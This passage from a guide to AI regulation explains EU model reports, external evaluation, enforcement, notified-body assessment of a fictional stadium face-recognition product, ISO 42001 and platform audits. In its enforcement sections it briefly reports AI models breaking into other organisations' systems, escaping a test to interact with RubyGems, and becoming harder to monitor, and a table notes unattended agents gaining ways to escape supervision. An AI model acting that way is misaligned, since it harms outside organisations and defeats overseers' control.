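*Changes that affect other models.* Tarn reports discoveries that matter beyond Heron, such as a much cheaper training method or a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow. Research notes and internal test results can support this part.

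*Updates.* Tarn revises the report when it has reasonable grounds to think the report's justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a large improvement in Heron's abilities. Each revision needs a version number and a log that explains what changed and why.

| Date | What Tarn owes |
|---|---|
| July 3, 2028 | A confirmed safety framework, at least two weeks before launch and within four weeks of notifying the Commission about Heron. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. |
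| July 17, 2028 | The model report, or an interim version with the reasons for going ahead and the changes that affect other models |
| August 7, 2028 | The remaining parts, if Tarn sent an interim version and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith |
| Before a deliberate change to Heron goes on sale | A full new risk assessment and an updated report, if the change materially undermines the justification |
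| Within five business days of confirming any update | The updated report |
| January 17, 2029 | A six-month update, if Heron is among Tarn's most capable models |

Tarn can skip the six-month update if Heron hasn't changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if Heron counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier model for every risk.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. This gives it a large advantage over Illinois, which can normally see only what the developer has left in. The public gets less, because Tarn has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

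### How long to keep the records

Tarn must keep detailed descriptions of Heron's architecture, evaluations, safety measures and use in other products for at least ten years after Heron goes on the market. It must keep incident records for at least five years from the date of the record or the incident, whichever is later. Signatories must also track their key risk decisions, but the code sets no retention period for those records. Ten years is the sensible choice, because an evaluation log is hard to interpret without the minutes of the meeting where it was used.

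Tarn has to write the detailed descriptions in advance and keep them up to date. It can keep the records of its decisions in separate places and compile them when the AI Office asks. But a developer that waits for a formal request before compiling them is likely to find gaps, and an incomplete answer can lead to a fine. The evidence file for Illinois would cover much of the material if Tarn added the architecture description and the random samples.

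### Who counts as an independent external evaluator

Before each launch, the developer's own staff must test the model for each systemic risk, and qualified independent evaluators must do so too unless an exception applies. The code doesn't specify how many evaluators a developer needs. One team could cover several risks if it has the expertise for each.

*Qualified* evaluators have significant expertise in the risk and are skilled and experienced in testing models. They need proper information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets if they will see any. The code suggests that members of a testing team have credentials such as a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used test, or three years' work in the field. It also accepts equivalent experience, which is wise because some good testers have no doctorate.

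*Independent* evaluators have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and are free from its control in reaching conclusions. The code asks for contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. It doesn't ban fees or limit the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer. A laboratory that earns 5 percent of its income from Tarn is probably independent, and one that earns 70 percent is not. Tarn has to judge the cases in between and should record its reasons.

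The evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, their access includes Heron's internal calculations, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards, since a filter can hide a model's capabilities. They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results and enough computing power to repeat their tests. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most tests. Tarn may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or Heron's answers without their permission.

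All of this would improve on the black-box access that most evaluators have had. But "adequate" and "appropriate" are open to dispute, and an evaluator would be wise to get the details into the contract, as METR and others have learned at Anthropic and OpenAI.

After launch, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions on the market, including the counterparts with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. They must publish criteria for choosing among applicants, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. A developer can delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. This limit is much better for evaluators than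 the general veto Anthropic once held over METR's reviews.

### Does Tarn's next model need outside evaluation?

Suppose Tarn builds Wren, a cheaper model that can operate a computer unattended for a whole day. Tarn needs to work through four questions.

**1. Does the duty apply?** It applies because Tarn has signed the chapter, intends to sell Wren in the EU, and trained Wren with 4 × 10^25 operations, which is enough for the Act to presume a systemic risk.

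**2. Is there a safe reference model?** A safe reference model is an earlier model that Tarn can compare with Wren. Heron qualifies if it has been through the full risk assessment, Tarn found its risks acceptable, the AI Office has its report, and nothing since has cast doubt on that result. Tarn built Heron, so it knows enough about it. This example assumes that Heron qualifies.

**3. Is Wren similarly safe?** Tarn answers this separately for each risk. Tarn must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. Wren must score no higher than Heron on short tests of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Wren must also have no other known difference from Heron that would materially raise the risk. Wren scored 70 on the general test and Heron scored 71, so general ability doesn't rule out an exemption.

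| Risk | Heron's score | Wren's score | Other relevant difference | Outside evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | 37 | 33 | Unattended work might help with long projects | Not if Tarn can show that it doesn't matter |
| Cyberattacks | 41 | 52 | Unattended work | Yes |
| Loss of control | 28 | 27 | Unattended work creates new ways to escape supervision | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | 35 | 35 | None known | No |

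Wren scores lower than Heron on loss of control but still needs an evaluation, because its new freedom to work alone creates a different kind of danger. The biology exemption is the weakest, since a tester could reasonably ask whether a model that works all day can plan an experiment that Heron would have abandoned. Tarn would do better to pay for the biology evaluation than to rely on a disputed exemption.

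**4. Can Tarn find an evaluator?** Tarn opens a public call for 20 business days, which the code gives as an example of a proper search. A security firm takes the work on cyberattacks. Two laboratories offer to test for loss of control, but one gets most of its income from Tarn, and the other is busy until a month after the planned launch.

Tarn may go ahead without that evaluation if it began searching early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the exception in its model report. If Tarn opened the call only ten weeks before launch, the AI Office could fairly say that this wasn't early. Tarn would do better to wait a month for the second laboratory, since nobody outside Tarn has tested unattended work.

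A search of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks. Tarn also needs time to compare applicants, agree a contract and act on the results, so it should open the call at least three or four months before launch.

### Where a third-party auditor could fit

The code doesn't require a third-party audit. Once a year, or sooner if something goes badly wrong, a signatory must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework, but its own staff can do this. An Illinois auditor's findings would be good evidence of whether the signatory has followed its framework. Assessing whether the framework is adequate goes further than the Illinois audit, which accepts the developer's thresholds as they are.

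Signatories must also make someone responsible for "assurance", which means telling the board or a similar body whether risk management is good enough. They use internal auditors for this, and outside ones "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties using practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives a detailed checklist for dividing them. A company writing its first framework could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU chapter and also on California's SB 53.

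### How the AI Office can look behind the report

Everything in a model report comes from the developer or from evaluators the developer chose. The Act gives the Commission powers to check this information, and *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out those powers article by article.

If the AI Office doubts Wren's biology exemption, it can use Article 91 to demand the full test logs and the reasons for the exemption. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to Wren and test it, using its own staff or independent experts it appoints. Under Article 93, the Commission can order Tarn to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall Wren in the EU. Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with Tarn, in which Tarn can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

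Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For Tarn, with $600 million in revenue, the maximum would be around $18 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also fine a developer for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model. Tarn's lawyers should therefore check each answer against the underlying records. If Tarn ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one under threat of a fine (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

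The AI Office also gets information from employees, who can use a secure whistleblower tool, and from companies that build products on someone else's model, which can complain through a separate channel. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises the office on model testing. A whistleblower may be the most valuable source, because a test of Wren can't reveal that Tarn left a bad result out of its report.

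### The first four months of enforcement

The first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests, and that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give external evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. OpenAI declined about half of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss, and a developer in that position would need to have its written reasons ready.

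Some leading developers got no request at first because they were already in close contact with the Commission. But by mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says the Office sent them after finding the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

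According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know that their model was involved. Outside researchers described the RubyGems attack publicly in September. An evaluator who tested the finished model might never have heard of the incident.

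The incident also exposed a legal uncertainty. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, so it is unclear how the Commission's powers apply to a model still in testing. The Commission says the duty to manage risk applies from the start of a model's large training run until the model is retired. The code supports the Commission on the duty, since it requires signatories to assess risks throughout development. But the model report isn't due until a model goes on the market. If Tarn used Wren only internally, the AI Office might never receive a report on it, whereas Illinois would still get quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use.

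### Wide exceptions and heavy duties

In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties rely too much on developers' self-declarations. They want stricter enforcement, with the EU able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

The exceptions to outside evaluation add to this problem. Tarn decides whether Wren is similarly safe, and it writes the call for evaluators. It could offer low pay and a short deadline, get no suitable replies, and launch without outside evaluation. The text also appears to allow a chain of exemptions. If Wren is exempt and passes its own full assessment, it can become the reference model for Tarn's next release. After five releases that each improve by a "minor" 2 percent, the total improvement is about 10 percent, and outsiders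 may have tested none of the five. Tarn can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated.

The exemptions have reasonable defenses. Without one for companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one, a shortage of evaluators could keep a model off the market even if it was safe. Similar models don't all need the same tests, and repeating them would take up the time of a small number of evaluators. Tarn must also justify each exemption to a regulator that can ask for the evidence and run its own tests on the model.

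That last reply depends on the regulator having enough people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit in July. METR had six people at Anthropic alone. The experts who led drafting of the chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With its present staff, the AI Office can investigate a few suspicious reports thoroughly but can't check them all.

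Meta makes the opposite complaint, that the code restricts innovation. From a company of its size, this is unconvincing as an objection to the model report, since a careful developer should already have most of the contents. The burden is more serious for smaller companies. The drafters expected the systemic-risk duties to cover only 5 to 15 developers, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. Many will be well behind the best models, and the drafters have asked the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier to contest.

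The code lets small and medium-sized companies write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help finding evaluators. But the similarly-safe exemption favours established developers, because a signatory must know its reference model well. Tarn can compare Wren with Heron, but a start-up with its first large model has no predecessor of its own and can't inspect a rival's closed model. Unless it finds a suitable open one, it will have to pay for outside evaluations that Tarn can sometimes skip.

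## High-risk systems in the EU: the technical file, the notified body and ISO 42001

Most companies that have to prepare evidence under the EU's AI Act sell software that does things like rank job applicants, score borrowers or read X-rays, and will never train a frontier model. The Act treats this software as high-risk because of what customers use it for, regardless of the model's size. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Sometimes the developer does this check itself. Otherwise it needs a *notified body*, an assessor that an EU country has designated and reported to the European Commission. The notified body audits the company and its system against the law and issues a certificate if they pass.

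Sorrel is a fictional Belgian company with 60 employees and €8 million in annual revenue. Its product, Gatelist, compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of 300 banned supporters and alerts staff to a match. The Act lists this as high-risk "remote biometric identification". A phone that checks its owner's face before unlocking is not on the list. Data protection law also requires the clubs that buy Gatelist to have a legal basis for scanning faces, and a conformity assessment doesn't provide one.

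### Self-assessment or a notified body

Annex III of the Act lists eight high-risk areas, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and policing. A separate group covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the assessment route for each, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended some of these routes.

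For biometric systems, the route depends on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission has accepted as matching the law.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric, and the developer has fully applied harmonised standards for the Act's requirements | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Biometric, and the standards don't exist or the developer applied only part of them | A notified body, unless the developer can use substitute specifications from the Commission |
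| Biometric, for police, immigration or asylum authorities | If the notified-body route applies, a public market surveillance authority takes that role |
| The other seven Annex III areas, such as recruitment and credit | The developer |
| AI in a medical device or similar product | Whoever the rules for that product require |

In a self-assessment, the developer checks, without an outside assessor, that its quality management system meets the Act, that its technical file shows the AI system meets the requirements, and that its design process and later monitoring match the file. A company can therefore assess its own recruitment software and sell it, even if the software will reject thousands of job applicants, while a stadium camera needs an outside assessment. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to the other seven areas, taking into account how well self-assessment works and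 whether there are enough assessors. A shortage of assessors would be a fair reason to wait, since companies couldn't sell their products until someone was available to assess them. Until the rule changes, buyers of recruitment software should ask whether anyone outside the company has assessed it.

The Omnibus created another assessment route for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. If Tarn built a rival to Gatelist on Heron, the AI Office would be responsible for any outside assessment, and the Commission would entrust the work to a notified body. Tarn would pay that body but apparently would not choose it. Brundage has suggested a similar rule for audits of frontier developers. Sorrel does not train a general-purpose model, so it can choose its own assessor.

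### The new dates, and the systems that escape them

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The Omnibus moved that date to December 2, 2027, and delayed the requirements for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. The legislators blamed late standards and slow preparation by national governments. They also moved machinery out of the main regime, so makers of AI-controlled machines will follow machinery law instead. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law by August 2028.

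A system on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. If Sorrel lawfully sells a single copy of Gatelist in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change.

This exemption is understandable for a lift or a scanner with a long working life. For software, it rewards developers for not making improvements, because a company with an inaccurate face-matching system can avoid assessment by leaving it unchanged. Few will manage that for long, since software needs updates. A developer that plans to improve its product should prepare the file now rather than rely on the exemption.

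In this example, Sorrel will launch Gatelist in 2028, so it needs the full assessment.

### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

A developer that follows a harmonised standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. For example, the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and a standard can turn that into procedures an engineer can follow and an assessor can check.

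The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request. The Commission says its officials attend the meetings but don't draft the text. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it and, if it accurately reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, at which point the presumption begins.

The first standard to be completed was the one for quality management systems, EN 18286:2026 (drafted as prEN 18286). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its adoption to July 12, 2026 and its citation to October 14. Companies that followed the standard in the three months between those dates did not yet have a presumption of conformity.

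Following EN 18286 will make Sorrel's assessment easier but won let Sorrel skip the notified body, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything." EN 18286 covers the company's procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, which Article 17 of the Act requires. To assess itself, the maker of a biometric system has to apply harmonised standards for a different set of requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, which concern the AI system and include data, human oversight and accuracy. The committee that writes the AI standards has published 18 documents and is still developing 35, according to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal. Sorrel should plan for an outside assessment and treat self-assessment as a possibility for a later product.

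People also disagree about who should write these rules. Companies have good reason to send staff to standards committees, and a weak standard would benefit every developer that followed it. On November 27, 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the bodies that develop AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Industry engineers know things that officials don't, but because a standard can determine whether an outsider ever examines a biometric system, the public should be able to see who argued for what.

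### Annex IV, item by item

The technical file is the evidence file for a high-risk system. Annex IV lists nine things it must contain, and the Omnibus left that list unchanged. (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every addition and deletion in the rest of the Act.) For Gatelist, the nine are:

1. *A general description.* This covers Gatelist's purpose, its version, the hardware and software it needs, the forms in which Sorrel sells it, and the screens and instructions that club staff will use.
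2. *How Sorrel built it.* This is the longest part. It includes design choices and the reasons for them, components from other companies, training data, oversight measures, planned changes, cybersecurity, and test reports that the responsible people have signed and dated.
3. *How it works in use.* Sorrel states Gatelist's limits, its accuracy for particular groups of people, the harm it could foreseeably cause and the kind of images it needs.
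4. *Why the performance measures are suitable.*
5. *The risk management system.*
6. *Changes over the system's lifetime.*
7. *The harmonised standards Sorrel applied.* Where it applied none, it describes in detail how it met the requirements instead.
8. *The EU declaration of conformity*, in which Sorrel formally takes responsibility for compliance.
9. *The plan for monitoring Gatelist after sale.* The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template, which leaves developers only three months to use them.

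Most weak files have something under every heading. They fail because an assessor can't use what is there to check anything.

| Subject | Inadequate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "We trained on two million licensed images." | A datasheet for each source with its origin, labelling method and exclusions, and a comparison with the people who pass through stadium gates |
| Testing | "Gatelist is 99.9 percent accurate." | A signed report with the build number, images from real gate cameras, and false alarms and missed matches for each group |
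| Human oversight | A manual that tells staff to "review alerts carefully" | Records of a trial in which trained staff had to catch planted false matches, with the number they caught |
| Risk management | A spreadsheet from 2026 that rates every risk "medium" | For each risk, the measure taken, the test of that measure, and the person who accepted the risk that remained |
| Changes over time | "Various improvements" | A log of every build, with the reason for it, the tests Sorrel reran and a decision on whether it needed a new assessment |

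The accuracy claim in the second row shows why Annex IV has a separate item on performance measures. In a trial with 20,000 visitors, Gatelist raised 20 false alarms, a rate of 0.1 percent. It also spotted four of the five banned supporters who tried to get in. Staff therefore received 24 alerts, and five in six were false. "99.9 percent accurate" is true for visitors who aren't on the list, but a steward deciding whether to stop someone needs to know how often alerts are wrong.

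Human oversight matters a great deal at that rate. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and Gatelist's logs must identify them. If the second steward can see that the first has already pressed "confirm", she will probably agree, and the log will record two checks when there was only one. Sorrel should hide the first answer until the second steward has given hers, test this design in a trial, and put the results in the file.

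Sorrel bought the face-recognition model inside Gatelist from a supplier, so Sorrel has never seen the original training data. The Act requires a written agreement that gives Sorrel the information and technical access it needs to comply, and the Omnibus introduced a fine for breaching that duty. Sorrel should sign the agreement before it pays for the model, because it will have much less bargaining power afterwards.

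To compare error rates between groups when testing for bias, Sorrel may need sensitive information such as ethnicity. The Omnibus allows this when other data won't do, but Sorrel must not share the information with other parties, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must still keep the technical file for ten years, so it should design tests whose signed results, counts and scoring code can be understood without the deleted labels. Because an assessor is also another party, Sorrel should agree with the notified body in advance how an assessor can check the results.

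Smaller companies, including Sorrel, can fill in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The form simplifies only how a company presents the nine items, so an assessor will still want to see how many faces Sorrel tested.

### How to choose a notified body

*Designation* comes first. A national authority assesses applicants and notifies the Commission of those it approves, which the Commission then lists in a public database called NANDO. The Future of Life Institute keeps an overview of each country's authorities. A testing firm that calls itself "AI Act ready" can't issue the certificate Sorrel needs unless it is listed in NANDO for the AI Act.

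*Scope* is easier to overlook. A body may assess only the kinds of system its designation covers, and the Omnibus added a list of codes to specify them. To assess Gatelist, a body needs AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. A well-known medical-device assessor without these codes would not qualify. If Sorrel added a chatbot that answered stewards' questions, the body might also need AIH 0301, for generative AI.

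The EU's independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. A notified body must be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its staff may help design or market high-risk AI systems, and the body may not offer consultancy that conflicts with its independence. It can't, for example, sell Sorrel a better test after finding the company's testing inadequate. Sorrel should also ask about the body's sister companies, since large testing groups often have a consulting arm.

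*Competence* is harder to check. Under the European Commission's *Article 32*, a body that meets the relevant harmonised standards for assessors is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies. This is a sensible way to speed up designation, but it doesn't guarantee that the person reviewing the file has ever tested a face-recognition system, so Sorrel should ask.

There may not yet be a notified body designated for the AI Act. After legislators agreed the Omnibus in May 2026, Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, complained that almost two years had gone largely unused and warned that designation might not begin until early 2027. If so, the first designated bodies will have less than a year before the biometric rules apply. Developers should check the official count in NANDO about once a month.

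Notified bodies that already assess regulated products, such as medical devices, can temporarily assess the AI inside them if the authorities have checked certain aspects of the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. A body that needs approval under both sets of rules can make a single application where the product law provides for one. These provisions don't help Sorrel, because stadium face recognition has no earlier product law and therefore no existing assessors. Sorrel should contact likely notified bodies while they are still applying for designation and ask when they expect to take clients.

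### From draft file to certificate

Sorrel starts its file in January 2027. In June, an employee who didn't write it picks twenty statements and tries to trace each to a record. She can't trace seven of them, including the claim that Gatelist works equally well for everyone. The engineers had tested Gatelist on 400 people with darker skin and found no false alarms, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 0.75 percent. The team wrongly decides to submit the file anyway.

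In September, Sorrel applies to a notified body. It submits the file and the documents on its quality management system, and declares that it hasn't made the same application elsewhere. The declaration stops a developer from running several assessments at once and choosing the most favorable. Overly optimistic answers are also risky, because giving a notified body incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to 1 percent of turnover, which is €80,000 for Sorrel.

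In November, two assessors visit. They compare the written procedures with what people do, and find that Sorrel approves new builds in a chat channel, although its procedure requires a signed form. Because Sorrel has followed EN 18286, the assessors can presume that the procedures meet the Act, but they still have to check that Sorrel uses them.

The technical assessment takes longer. The assessors can get full access to the training and test data where they need it, and can ask for further tests or run their own. They can demand access to the model and its parameters only if every other reasonable method has failed. They notice that the photographs of the 400 people were taken in a bright studio, while most matches kick off in the evening. In January 2028 they run 4,000 suitable images from gate cameras, each of a different person with darker skin, and Gatelist raises 22 false alarms, a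 rate of 0.55 percent. On a match day with 2,000 such visitors, it would wrongly flag about 11 of them, which is more than half the number of false alarms in Sorrel's trial.

If the notified body refused the certificate because of the training data, Sorrel would have to retrain the model and apply again. The notified body hasn't decided yet, so Sorrel retrains the model with more evening images and repeats the test with 10,000 people. This time there are 8 false alarms, or 0.08 percent, compared with 0.05 percent for other visitors. The Act sets no maximum error rate. This assessor accepts the remaining difference, provided that Sorrel discloses it in the instructions and monitors it, but a stricter assessor might ask for more work.

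On April 28, 2028, the notified body issues a certificate for this version of Gatelist, valid for at most four years. Sorrel can sell Gatelist once it signs its declaration of conformity, registers the system in the EU database, and adds the CE mark (the sign of compliance on products sold in the EU) with the notified body's number. The notified body returns for periodic audits of the quality management system and can test Gatelist again.

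These visits matter because a company can change what it makes after the assessor leaves. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was certifying its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. For Gatelist, the assessor should at least compare the build running at a stadium with the certified build.

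### After a substantial modification

A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment, even if the modified system stays with its current customer. A modification is substantial if the developer didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

Gatelist adjusts its sensitivity each month to the lighting at each stadium. These adjustments aren't a substantial modification because Sorrel described them in the original file, with limits and a test for each one. The exemption covers systems that keep learning after sale, but only if the file specifies the changes in advance. A general statement that Gatelist may improve over time would not be enough.

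In March 2029, Sorrel adds support for a new camera. It has to tell the notified body before making any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Sorrel reruns its tests with the new camera, gets nearly the same results and receives a supplement.

In October, a chain of shopping centres wants to use Gatelist to spot shoplifters. This takes little new code, but it changes the system's purpose. Shoppers haven't bought a ticket or seen a notice about banned supporters, and children will walk past the cameras all day. Sorrel needs a new risk analysis and a new conformity assessment before it sells this version, though clubs can keep using the old one. A company's change log should make it hard to present such a change as the same product entering a new market.

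If a club that uses Gatelist retrains it to recognise people by the way they walk, and the change is substantial, the club takes over the legal duties that Sorrel had as the system's developer. Sorrel must then give the club the documentation it needs, information about known faults, and technical access for testing.

The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to a document on IPEX, where EU institutions and national parliaments exchange papers. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, already covers the subject in its guide to conformity assessment. Until the Commission's guidelines appear, each time Sorrel decides whether a borderline change is substantial, it should write down its reasoning the same day.

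### What an ISO 42001 certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and routines rather than its software. The company must assess the risks of its AI and how that AI affects people, make someone responsible, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company records which it applies and why it leaves out the others.

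A certification body first reads the company's documents, then visits to check that people follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the body returns every year. If the audit is honest, a reader can conclude that the management system exists and is in use. A company with such a system probably has records, named owners and a habit of fixing faults, and it will assemble its Annex IV file much faster than a company starting from nothing.

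But the auditor doesn't test whether Gatelist recognises faces correctly, and ISO 42001 sets no maximum error rate and largely leaves companies to decide which risks are acceptable. Sorrel could hold a valid certificate with a false-alarm rate of 0.55 percent if it had assessed that risk and followed its own procedure for accepting it. Anthropic had held an ISO 42001 certificate for a year when an early version of Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's systems in January 2026. The incident doesn't show that the certificate was wrong, because certification didn't guarantee how the models would act.

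Nor does ISO 42001 give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European bodies wrote EN 18286 for that purpose.

| What Sorrel shows a customer | What the customer can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 certificate | Sorrel runs a management system for the AI work named in the certificate | Whether Gatelist works, and whether it meets the Act |
| Evidence that Sorrel follows EN 18286 | Its quality management system presumably meets Article 17 | Whether Gatelist meets the requirements on data, oversight and accuracy |
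| The notified body's certificate | The version assessed met the Act's requirements | Later changes, other uses, and whether the club may lawfully scan faces |
| CE mark without a notified body's number | Sorrel declares that Gatelist complies | Whether any outsider has checked |

### ISO 42006 and accreditation checks

ISO doesn't issue certificates or approve the companies that do, so any company can issue one that says "ISO 42001". ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies that audit AI management systems. It adds to the general rules for certification bodies, particularly on what auditors must know about AI, so a body that follows it shouldn't assign an auditor whose only experience is in unrelated fields.

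*Accreditation* checks whether the certification body follows such rules. A national accreditation body, such as BELAC in Belgium or DAkkS in Germany, examines a certification body's methods and staff, then accredits it for particular standards. Accreditation therefore applies to the firm that certified Sorrel, not to Sorrel itself. An accredited firm can still do bad work, but the accreditation body can investigate it and withdraw its accreditation.

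A club considering Gatelist can check Sorrel's certificate in about half an hour:

1. Find the accreditation body's name on the certificate, then look up the certification body in the accreditation body's own directory. A logo on a PDF proves very little.
2. Confirm that the accreditation covers ISO 42001. A firm with accreditation only for information security can't lend it to an AI certificate.
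3. Ask the certification body whether the certificate is still valid, using contact details from the directory.
4. Read the scope. "Customer-support software, Antwerp office" doesn't cover Gatelist if a team in Ghent builds it.
5. Ask for the list of controls that Sorrel left out, and its reasons.

Sorrel should make the same checks before it hires anyone. Compliance software can legitimately collect records and fill in templates, but the auditor has to examine the evidence and reach its own conclusion. If a salesperson offers a certificate within a week, or shows Sorrel a finished audit report before anyone has interviewed an employee, Sorrel should find another firm. Sorrel should also ask whether the auditor gets all its clients from one software company.

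## Audits of large online platforms: what regulators did with the findings

The EU has barely begun to assess high-risk AI systems, but it already has experience with audits of large online platforms. Since 2023, its Digital Services Act (DSA) has required yearly independent audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The audits examine how a service handles illegal content, protects children and runs its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. They resemble the AI safety audits Illinois will require, because in both cases the company chooses and pays an auditor who judges whether it obeys the law.

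### The rules in Article 37

Article 37 of the DSA requires these audits, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) details how auditors should conduct them. The auditor separately judges the platform's compliance with each of its obligations, often 60 to 90 of them, and with any voluntary codes it has joined under the DSA.

The DSA's independence rules go further than those in Illinois. Both laws ban fees that depend on the result, but *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that the DSA also stops a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. A firm also can't take the job if, in the previous 12 months, it sold the platform non-audit services related to the subject of the audit. This would exclude a firm that designed the platform's complaints system during that period, but not one that audits its accounts, so EY could audit Facebook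 and YouTube under the DSA while also auditing their parent companies' accounts.

Auditors need proven expertise in risk management and the relevant technology. Several firms can pool their expertise, but each must be independent. The platform must give the auditors access to its data and premises and answer their questions, and it must not interfere with their choice of samples.

The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels in ordinary auditing, and give each obligation one of three verdicts: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor who lacks enough evidence can issue a disclaimer, declining to reach a conclusion. A single negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative. If the opinion is anything less than positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe.

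The platform then has one month to adopt an *audit implementation report*, which sets out what it will do about each recommendation. It may refuse a recommendation but must explain why and describe any alternative measures. Illinois has no equivalent report. The Commission and a national regulator receive the full documents, while Illinois normally gets only a redacted copy.

The platform must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit, but can remove confidential information from them. Others can find it hard to check what the platform removed. The Commission refused to release passages that X, formerly Twitter, had removed from a published report on its compliance. The European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for relying on a general presumption against disclosure (Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*).

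According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission can consider audit results when it supervises a platform. It doesn't have to respond to them.

### One negative finding, followed for two years

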